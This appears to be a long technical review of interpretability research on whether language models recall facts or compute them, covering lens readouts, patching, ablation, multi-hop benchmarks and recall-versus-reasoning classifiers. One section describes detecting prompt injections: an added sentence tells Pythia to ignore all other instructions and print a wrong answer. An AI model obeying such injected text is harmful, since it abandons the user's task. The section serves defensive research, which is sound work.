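Experiments on Gemma-3-4B-it by Zahedi and colleagues show that an intervention can contradict a classification based on the order in which facts become readable. In questions about American cities, the state became readable before its capital in 92% of cases. In questions about cities elsewhere, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, so a rule based on order would classify most of these as direct recall. But when the researchers swapped the state or country at the city's name, they redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

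When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 92%. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in layer 21 at the word "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%. The edit was not made at the last token of the question, where the model outputs the answer.

The researchers found that the model did not use the state or country at that last token, although the trajectory there looks like a clear case of computation, with "Texas" as the top word at layer 25 and "Austin" following. The model had already used the bridge at the city's name, and "Texas" may appear at the end only because it accompanied information that attention brought over. Someone who decoded only the last token would be right that the model used Texas but wrong about where.

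The opposite mistake is to conclude that a word is absent from the vector because the lens doesn't show it. The Jacobian lens ranks the key word poorly in Gemma's antonym and translation tasks, and swapping that word along the lens's directions changed the answer in at most 1% of cases. Copying the whole vector from a prompt with a different word worked for 80% of the antonyms and 88% of the translations. So the vector contained the word in a form that later layers could use, although the lens barely detected it. Unlike a bridge entity, these words were in the prompt, but a model could represent a bridge entity in the same way.

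### How many hops without writing

The number of hops that models can do without writing out intermediate steps has grown quickly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests models on questions that combine facts rarely found together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The bridge is 86, the atomic number of radon, and few texts probably mention both radon and Tesla's death. Greenblatt designed each template so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time. The questions also avoid phrases like "17th US president", which a model may treat as little more than another name for Andrew Johnson.

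| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the question. Without these numbers, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. The extra tokens give the model more positions to work in but no extra layers, so it isn't obvious why they help. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly, so he counted any response that included it as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the interface reporting it.

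Combining facts in parallel is much easier than chaining them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 86% of questions that asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. Its accuracy fell to 7% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. The model can look up the two numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

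Depth could explain this limit. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on chains of two to four hops. The models needed linearly more layers and exponentially more training data as the number of hops grew. We would expect the linear growth in layers if each hop uses its own layers and can start only after the previous hop is finished.

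OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages more. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and estimated its limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One set of prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the prompts identified that city in increasingly indirect ways:

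| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last step only requires knowing that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet adding it reduced Astra's accuracy by 42 percentage points. This pattern would be hard to explain if Astra linked the question directly to the answer. It fits better with Astra looking up the facts in sequence and running out of layers. However, longer questions may also be harder to parse, and the last prompt had only 20 trials.

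Subramani suspects that Astra's looped architecture helps, because running the same layers again gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in the early layers. If ordinary models fail because they find the bridge too late, a loop would do during normal use what back-patching did in the experiments. The prompts measured only Astra's answers, so this explanation is untested.

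## Testing by intervention whether readable information is used

A lens might show whether GPT-6 Astra forms the intermediate facts in Subramani's questions, but not whether its answers depend on them. A word may be readable even though no later layer uses it. Even if "spider" is readable whenever a model answers 8 and missing whenever it fails, the word and the answer may both result from the model having parsed the question correctly. To test whether the model uses "spider", researchers have to change it inside the model, as they did when they replaced it with "ant".

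### Patching, swapping and ablation

Researchers mostly make this change in one of three ways. In each case, the later layers run as usual on the altered state.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it holds fixed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | A whole internal state, or one component's output, which researchers copy from another run | The prompt, the weights and everything else at that layer | The copied state carries everything that differs between the two runs |
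| Swapping | The amounts of two concepts in a vector | The rest of the vector | Later layers may rebuild the original concept, or the new direction may contain part of the answer |
| Ablation | One component or direction, which researchers remove | Everything else at that layer | The model may compensate, or fail only because its internal state has become abnormal |

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted one, as in the causal tracing of facts, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted state into a normal run tests whether the original state was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first denoising and the second noising.

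Backup components can make the two tests give different results. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and a backup adds 3 only when the main component is missing. Removing the main component lowers the logit by only 1, although it normally contributes the full 4. Copying its output into a corrupted run where neither component adds to the logit raises the logit by 4. Someone who only tried removal would greatly underestimate how much the model relies on the main component.

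Removal can also do damage unrelated to the information removed. If a component's output normally varies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 (zero ablation) gives the later layers a value they never received in training. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the information but keeps the value within its normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting a prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different interpretations. It also found tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption make models behave abnormally.

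*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions commonly produce unnatural states, and that how much harm this does depends on several factors. In a Llama-based model, an extra training objective made the altered states more natural without reducing accuracy. Keeping altered states close to normal ones helps, but a state that looks nearly normal might still activate pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

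When swapping concepts, researchers also need to check whether later layers rebuild a concept, as in the tests with bridge entities. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers again separated the part of each concept that the Jacobian lens could read, here 6% to 7% of the variance, from the remainder. Swapping the readable part brought the replacement into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant lens readings at their original values, the 5% fell to zero, which again suggests that later layers had rebuilt the concept.

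A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one. The same researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question. The answer changed as predicted in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. Over all 192 trials, doubling the strength of the swap raised successes from 76 to 101, so some swaps had failed only because they were too weak. Swaps also failed more often when the original concept was barely present along the lens's direction, which left little to exchange.

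### A readable language that only some tasks use

Interventions are most informative when several tasks need the same information. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used short passages that never named the language they were in. They gave the model four kinds of task, and in each they replaced the lens's direction for the true language with that of another language at the question's tokens. For a Spanish passage, with French as the replacement, the results were as follows:

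| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as a famous author, the word for "hello" or the currency before the euro | García Márquez, "Hola", peseta | Victor Hugo, "Bonjour", franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

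For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. A model that relied on the swapped word would have treated the whole passage as French and answered no.

They repeated the experiment with eight passages. The name of the language was readable at similar rates in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answer in essentially every trial of the first two tasks and had little effect on the other two. The readouts alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

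The model didn't use the readable word, but it still used the information, since it could hardly have continued a passage in Spanish without representing the language in some form. It may have used other directions in the residual stream, or relied on the Spanish words themselves, which the swap didn't change.

Whether a model uses a readable word can also depend on the layer and the instruction. Another experiment used 63 sentences that each implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the implied country's direction in late layers of the workspace band made the model less likely to name that country under both instructions. Removing it in early layers of the band had almost no effect when the model was asked for the implied country, but when asked for a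 different one, the model named the implied country about five times as often as before. An equally large change that suppressed another country's direction had a much smaller effect, so general damage can explain only a small part of the increase.

### Accurate line breaks without a readable count

The opposite case is information that a model uses although the lens can't read it, such as the line length that Claude must track to break lines at a fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues compared this line-breaking task with two questions about the number of characters in a line, and in all three they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position. The results for one passage were:

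| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | Same line break |
| Give the number of characters in a line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Eleven passages showed the same pattern. The number was most readable when the task required the number's first letter, even though the model never had to write the number itself. The count therefore appears in the lens when the task requires the model to report it or use it in a further step.

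The swap's failure to move the line break is limited evidence, because exchanging the amounts of the two number words changes almost nothing if both are close to zero. The model's ability to break lines in the right places is better evidence that it uses a count.

Other tools can find the count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model represents the number of characters as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions of the residual stream. The model adds up token lengths to find this position, and attention heads then transform the curve. A lens that assigns one fixed direction to each number word could easily miss a count in this form.

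*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tested a similar representation by removing it. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in artificial text of a fixed width. Early in training, removing the dimensions associated with the count had no effect. Their influence on the task grew as the curve formed, at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

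Tense shows the same pattern as Claude's missing count. When the model continued a passage set in the past, it chose a next word that fitted the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. In a separate comparison, past-tense sentences raised a tense probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

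Counting characters involves an intermediate value, so a model may be computing even when a clean readout shows no such value. This holds even in a model and a band of layers where the lens usually works well.

### Fourteen tasks without the readable words

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated readable content in bulk. At every token position in a band of layers, they found the ten lens directions with the strongest activity and set the vector's component along each to zero. They spared the directions for any words among the model's top ten predictions in a normal run, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from outputting its answer. They tested three strengths, which differed in the number of layers ablated.

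On ordinary text, the ablation disturbed the next-token prediction at most positions much less than it disturbed two-hop answers. The fourteen tasks fell into three groups:

| Effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable, finding the odd one out |
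| Score well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without ablation | Two-hop questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher, trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Much smaller when the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), with and without written steps |

Two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero at the heaviest setting, as we would expect if the model needs the bridge entity. The mathematics problems fit the same explanation, because a model that writes 21 before 42 can read 21 back from the text and has less need to hold it internally.

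TriviaQA mostly tests whether a model can recall a fact without a source text, so its score should have held up if only computation depended on readable content, but it didn't. MMLU's score did hold up, even though MMLU also draws on stored knowledge. One difference is that MMLU lists the possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one, while in TriviaQA it has to produce the answer.

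The ablation may remove the retrieved answer itself. An answer can become readable at the name of a person or place in the question, many tokens before the model has to output it. The researchers probably applied their exemption separately at each position. If so, it would not protect the answer there, because the answer isn't yet a likely next token, and retrieval would fail even though it involved no intermediate value. Some trivia questions also describe a person or place indirectly, so the model may first have to identify that person or place, as it would a bridge entity. The overall score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

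A task's dependence on readable content is a poor test of whether it involves computation. Line wrapping involves computation but no readable count. TriviaQA is mainly retrieval, but performance on it drops when the readable words are removed. Gurnee and colleagues instead distinguish flexible from automatic processing, but they acknowledge that they can't predict which kind an arbitrary task will need. Calling a task automatic because the model can still do it after the ablation would only restate the result.

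### Separate components for recall and reasoning

If recall and reasoning relied on different parts of a model, researchers could disable one and leave the other intact. The abstract of *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports such selective losses in more than one model family. The detailed evidence is weaker, because it comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one version of the paper calls its ablation results inconclusive.

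Most of the analysis compares the model's internal activity on two sets of 30 questions about countries, capitals and continents. A recall question asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The researchers measured differences with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups:

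$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{recall}} - \mu_{\text{reasoning}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

For example, if the averages are 12 and 10 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, the effect size d is 1. Of the model's 784 attention heads, 583 met the criteria for specialisation, with an average effect size of 6.83. About 31% of the MLP neurons also responded differently to the two sets.

An effect size of 6.83 means the two groups barely overlap, which is a surprisingly large difference between recall and reasoning. The reasoning questions are much longer, which gives a head more tokens to spread its attention over. They also contain their own answer, so the model can copy "Europe" without combining the two facts. The measurements could therefore reflect prompt length, or the difference between recalling and copying.

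The order of the layers also gives little support to the idea that recall happens early and reasoning late. The analysis classified 15 of the 28 layers as specialised for recall, the latest being layer 25, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialised for reasoning.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, included a useful control in their ablation. They scored each attention head on how much it combined information with other heads rather than preserving it, based on how the sizes of the heads' outputs varied while the model wrote its answer. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the heads that scored highest for combining information reduced reasoning accuracy the most, removing the preserving heads reduced it the least, and removing random heads had an effect in between. The loss therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how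 many. The result doesn't show that the combining heads are specific to reasoning, since recall might need them too.

### Removing the weights behind memorised text

Researchers can also edit a model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove the weights that OLMo-2 7B, an open model, uses to recite memorised text. To find them, they used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights change. Weights used for many texts have high curvature on average, while those used for one memorised passage have low average curvature because changing them greatly affects that passage but hardly affects others.

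To separate the two, they split each weight matrix W into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Each part responds to a pattern v_j in its input by adding to its output along a direction u_i, with strength C_ij. Its estimated curvature is λ_i μ_j, where μ_j measures how strongly the input pattern occurs across ordinary text and λ_i measures how sensitive the prediction error is to changes along the output direction. Merullo and colleagues ranked the parts by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60% of its total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

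| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

The contrast between the two kinds of factual question fits the distinction between copying and recall from the weights. More surprisingly, arithmetic suffered more than the recall of facts. In one GSM8K problem, the edited OLMo model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Writing out the steps protected Claude from much of the damage when researchers removed its readable words, but it couldn't protect OLMo from an error in the addition itself.

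The intervention also affected some facts more than others. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by only a few percentage points. Merullo and colleagues connect this difference with how common the facts are in training text. Chief executives also differed from other stored facts under an unrelated method, where they were the facts that no affine map could recover from GPT-J.

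The arithmetic errors may occur because the model had memorised many sums, or parts of them such as the digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They might also occur because a precise adding procedure needs weights that little else uses. Low average curvature is consistent with both explanations, since it only shows that few texts rely on a weight, and Merullo and colleagues leave both open. The pattern of errors could help to decide between them. Deleting stored sums should break some additions and leave similar ones intact, whereas damaging a procedure should affect a whole class of sums, such as all those that need a carry.

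## Depth scores and classifiers that label answers as recalled or reasoned

Editing a model's activity or weights takes considerable work, and researchers must repeat much of it for each new kind of question. A prediction trajectory needs only one run of the model. Several groups have therefore reduced trajectories to a few numbers, and some have trained classifiers on such numbers to label answers as recalled or reasoned.

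### Four numbers from one trajectory

Suppose that a model with six layers and a vocabulary of four tokens completes "The capital of France is". At the last token, a lens gives these probabilities:

| Layer | Paris | Lyon | the | a | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from final layer (bits) | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 60% | 30% | 1.39 | 3.22 | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 45% | 20% | 1.81 | 2.00 | 4 |
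| 3 | 35% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 1.80 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 6% | 4% | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 90% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 6 | 80% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.02 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy measures how widely a layer spreads its probability. With q for the lens's distribution at layer ℓ, it is

$$H_\ell = -\sum_v q_\ell(v)\,\log_2 q_\ell(v)$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 2 bits if four tokens share it equally. The KL divergence measures how far a layer's distribution is from the model's output, and is also the tuned lens's training loss. The rank is the position of one chosen token when tokens are sorted by probability. Prediction depth is the layer after which the top token no longer changes. Here the top token is "the" twice, then "Lyon", then "Paris" from layer 4 onwards, so the prediction depth is 4.

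These measures differ on when the model settled. Most of the fall in KL divergence happens by layer 3, before "Paris" ranks first. Entropy is lowest at layer 5 and then rises. It is also equal at layers 1 and 4, because both layers have the same four probabilities, assigned to different tokens. Prediction depth doesn't measure the size of the top token's lead. "Lyon" leads by only five percentage points at layer 3, so a lens with a slight bias towards "Paris" would give a depth of 3.

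The late rise in entropy also occurs in real models. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports it across several model families, based on applying the logit lens to puzzles about family relationships. In Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct relationship was the top token for up to 50% of the longest puzzles in the middle layers, but for only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. In such cases, a formatting preference would make the prediction depth late.

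None of the four numbers measures how the model produced its answer. For example, a recalled capital city and a computed sum could both have a prediction depth of 4.

### Late learning and late settling

Belrose and colleagues tested what prediction depth tracks by comparing it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each question. They recorded the choices of 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B on multiple-choice tasks. A question's "iteration learned" is the first training step after which the model's choice stays the same. They calculated prediction depth in the fully trained model.

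With the tuned lens, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was positive on all eleven tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on eight of the tasks. With the logit lens, two correlations were negative, at −0.10 and −0.34, so the choice of lens can change the sign of the correlation.

An item can count as learned even if the model settles on a wrong answer. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia 12B was right 21.4% of the time, no better than guessing, but the correlation was still 0.50. Prediction depth therefore seems to track how readily a model settles on a choice, whether or not it can work out the right one.

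This is a problem for the idea that recalled answers settle early. A model presumably learns common facts early in training and rare ones late. If the correlation between when an answer is learned and the layer where it settles also holds among stored facts, a rare fact will settle in a late layer and look computed. The small transformers that Du and colleagues trained on partly wrong sums showed such a pattern, since they learned the wrong answers last and those answers also emerged last across the layers.

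### Common words and answer formats

A word's frequency also affects the layer at which it becomes the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues ran the tuned lens on passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions.

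Early layers are more likely to guess the output correctly when it is a common word. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. A depth score would rate the determiners as easier, but the difference may be unrelated to recall.

The lens may account for some of this pattern. When a vector contains little information about the next token, a tuned lens minimises its loss by producing something close to the model's average output, which favours common words. Gupta and colleagues tested for a training artefact by reducing the influence of "the" on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, but "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This makes a simple artefact less likely, but the untrained logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first in the same layers. The difference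 in depth between a common answer and a rare one therefore depends on the lens.

In *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) applied the logit lens to the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B and found a similar order, with conjunctions settling at layer 22 on average and proper nouns at layer 28. However, the method assigned the last layer to any token that never settled, so the figure for proper nouns may mostly reflect tokens whose rank kept changing.

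Rathi also combined several features of a trajectory into an uncertainty score, which distinguished right from wrong predictions slightly better than the model's final probability did. The features describe the rank of the correct token, so calculating the score requires already knowing the answer. The feature with the most weight was the share of layers in which the correct token ranked in the top ten. This is close to measuring whether the model got the answer right, which gives the score an unfair advantage over the final probability.

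The format of the answer matters too. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the four option letters rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the layers and competed with one another in the second half. To check this without a lens, they copied the internal state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer.

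Some labels also tend to rank higher than others before the final layer. On the sentiment task, "positive" had the better average rank until the last layer, so a correct "negative" would tend to have a greater prediction depth. Lee and Yoshinaga found the same bias in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* when they asked Llama and Qwen models whether statements were true. "True" and related words tended to rise earlier than "False", whichever answer the model finally gave. A depth score could therefore make "False" answers look more reasoned than "True" ones.

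Confidence is harder to separate from recall, and it may explain much of the pattern Haviv and colleagues found for memorised idioms. Familiar wording could have a similar effect by making the model confident about a problem it still has to work out. A fair comparison would therefore hold the question, the answer token and the model's final confidence constant.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

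If reasoning takes successive layers, questions with more steps should use more of them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using a measure based on interventions instead of a lens. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what the later layers added at later tokens. With e_ℓ for the importance of layer ℓ, their depth score is

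$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

If three layers have importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (3 + 4 + 3) / 6, or about 1.7. If the importances are 1, 2 and 3, it rises to about 2.3.

The score did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in factual questions. Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens. The logit lens distribution at the current token began to approach the model's output around the halfway point. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, and that the model doesn't break a problem into parts and combine the results over successive layers.

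This conclusion is stronger than the depth score supports. The study used only 20 examples per difficulty level, and the score averages over many tokens of the answer. A model that writes out a solution can spread a hard problem over many tokens without needing more layers for any of them. Successful bridge swaps in other models also show that at least some answers depend on an intermediate result.

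Curth and colleagues designed their puzzles to avoid these difficulties. Each puzzle was a chain of two to ten links, and every answer was a single token. In a short one, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so the model has to call Elizabeth Michael's "daughter". In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on short chains began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all lengths.

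Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to track when information about a relationship reached the end of the puzzle. With longer chains, models generally started moving information between tokens at earlier layers, which leaves more layers for combining it. A model may therefore use more layers on a difficult problem by starting sooner, and a score that records only the layer where the answer appears would not reflect this.

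These results are limited evidence that models use their layers differently depending on the length of a chain. The comparison works because all the puzzles have the same format and small set of possible answers, so it doesn't provide a way to compare the name of a capital with the result of a sum. Longer chains were also harder for the models, so lower confidence could explain part of the delay.

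### Trajectories as anomaly detectors

A trajectory might still show that something unusual has happened, even if it can't show what. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to override its original task. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions. For half of the comparison, they added a sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

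For each prompt, they recorded the tuned lens's log-probability for every answer option at every layer. They fitted standard anomaly detectors only to ordinary prompts, with no examples of attacks. Their baseline measured how unusual the model's internal state was at a single middle layer, without using trajectories.

The table gives AUROCs for six of the tasks. The results for the two lenses use an anomaly detector called local outlier factor. An AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random injected prompt a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

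| Task | Accuracy before and after the attack | Tuned-lens trajectory | Logit-lens trajectory | Single middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67% to 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 83% to 49% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 61% to 7% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 73% to 32% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 96% to 63% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44% to 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

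The tuned lens outperformed the single-layer baseline only on ARC-Challenge. On a seventh task, MC TACO, the baseline was perfect and the tuned lens reached 0.68. So the trajectory was often an excellent detector, but following the prediction through the layers usually gave no advantage over using a single layer.

A model that obeys the injected sentence copies its answer from the prompt, so these detectors might be detecting copying. They might also be detecting the sentence itself, whose wording was the same in every attack except for the answer. Testing them on prompts with a similar sentence that the model ignores would help distinguish these explanations.

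Lee and Yoshinaga got similar results with true and false statements. They trained a small neural network on the logits of six groups of words, such as "True" and "No", across the layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network's input was at most 192 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a classifier that used the whole vector at one layer. Both classifiers were right about 90.5% of the time on statements about topics held out of training. On the other five models, the single-layer classifier was better by up to two percentage points. A trajectory is a compact summary, but neither experiment showed that it contains much information that one well-chosen layer lacks.

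### RADAR

In *RADAR*, Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues (2025) proposed a classifier to distinguish recall from reasoning. They present it as a way to detect contamination without access to training data. If a reasoning problem produces the internal pattern of recall, the model may have seen the answer during training.

The RADAR paper applies its method to DialoGPT-medium, a small chat model from Microsoft based on GPT-2. For each prompt, RADAR calculates 37 features. About half describe the trajectory, such as the entropy at each layer, the top token's probability, and the layer where that probability peaks. The others describe attention patterns and internal activity. Four standard classifiers, trained on 15 recall prompts and 15 reasoning prompts, vote on whether to label the answer as recalled or reasoned.

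On 100 test prompts, RADAR's labels matched the researchers' labels 93% of the time:

| Test prompts | Labels that matched |
|---|---|
| Clear recall | 20 of 20 |
| Clear reasoning | 20 of 20 |
| Complex reasoning | 30 of 30 |
| Ambiguous | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

The ambiguous prompts matter most because a contamination detector has to identify reasoning problems that the model solved by recall. The results on these prompts are worse than they look. Kattamuri and colleagues report 97.7% accuracy on all recall prompts and 89.3% on all reasoning prompts. Of the 100 prompts, 44 must be labelled recall and 56 reasoning, because no other split fits these figures. The ambiguous group must therefore contain 24 recall prompts and 6 reasoning prompts.

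All seven errors were in that group, and the percentages imply that one was a recall prompt and six were reasoning prompts. RADAR therefore misclassified every ambiguous reasoning prompt. Labelling the whole group as recall would have been correct for 24 of the 30 prompts (80%), slightly better than RADAR.

Some of RADAR's six errors may be correct classifications. Kattamuri and colleagues labelled each prompt by what it seems to require, not by how DialoGPT answered it. They labelled "2 + 2 equals" as recall but "What is the sum of 10 and 15?" as reasoning. The second prompt is in the ambiguous group, so RADAR must have classified it as recall. A model could easily have memorised that 10 and 15 make 25, in which case RADAR would be right and the label wrong. The experiment cannot determine whether DialoGPT recalled the sum or computed it.

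The labels also follow the wording of the prompts. "The capital of France is" counts as recall, while "If X is the capital of France, then X is" counts as reasoning, although both require the same fact. Four of the paper's five example reasoning prompts begin with "If". A classifier that checked only for this word would label those four correctly and label the sum of 10 and 15 as recall, as RADAR did.

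Prompt length could directly affect RADAR's features. RADAR measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention, and the published formula adds up the entropy over all positions in the prompt. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens, the total is about 4.8 for a 5-token prompt and 27.9 for a 15-token prompt. RADAR counts a head as specialised if its total is below 1.5, so heads tend to look less specialised on longer prompts. Kattamuri and colleagues interpret specialised heads as a sign of recall, but the example recall prompts are also much shorter than most of the example reasoning prompts.

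Several features have names that suggest interventions the researchers did not carry out. The "activation patching effect" and "direct logit attribution" are both the average attention entropy divided by 10. The number of "critical components" is the number of specialised heads. Kattamuri and colleagues disclose that these are proxies, but proxies based on attention can't show which components the answer depended on.

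Most importantly, they tested no items that they knew to be in DialoGPT's training data or knew to be absent from it. They also don't report whether the model answered the prompts correctly. RADAR's 93% therefore measures how well it distinguishes two kinds of prompt, not how well it detects contamination.

### A single direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the same distinction in the residual stream, without a lens. They divided questions into a reasoning set and a memory set, averaged the model's vectors at the last token of the question for each set, and subtracted:

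$$r_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{reasoning}}(h_\ell) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{memory}}(h_\ell)$$

A new vector's score is its component along r. The reasoning set included school mathematics, and the memory set included trivia. For a broader exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question required.

In LLaMA3-8B, scores along this direction had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings. But GPT-4o rated the questions, not how LLaMA answered them, so, as with RADAR, the direction may show only that the model represents what kind of question it has received.

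Hong and colleagues have better evidence from interventions. They moved the model's internal state along the direction, towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for the others. This raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 33.4% to 35.6% on trivia. Across models and tasks, gains ranged from nothing to 15.5 percentage points. The direction therefore influences answers, though it might do so by changing how fully the model writes out its solution.

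In another test, they selected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Moving the state to the side that matched the rating raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because the sample contained only wrong answers. Comparing this result with a push of the same size in a random direction would show how much of the gain was specific to the chosen direction.

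The experiment most relevant to contamination compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the variations than on the originals, and a small push slightly improved accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory to solve it. This is reasonable, but they did not check the training data, and accuracy on the variations may simply be more sensitive to any disturbance.

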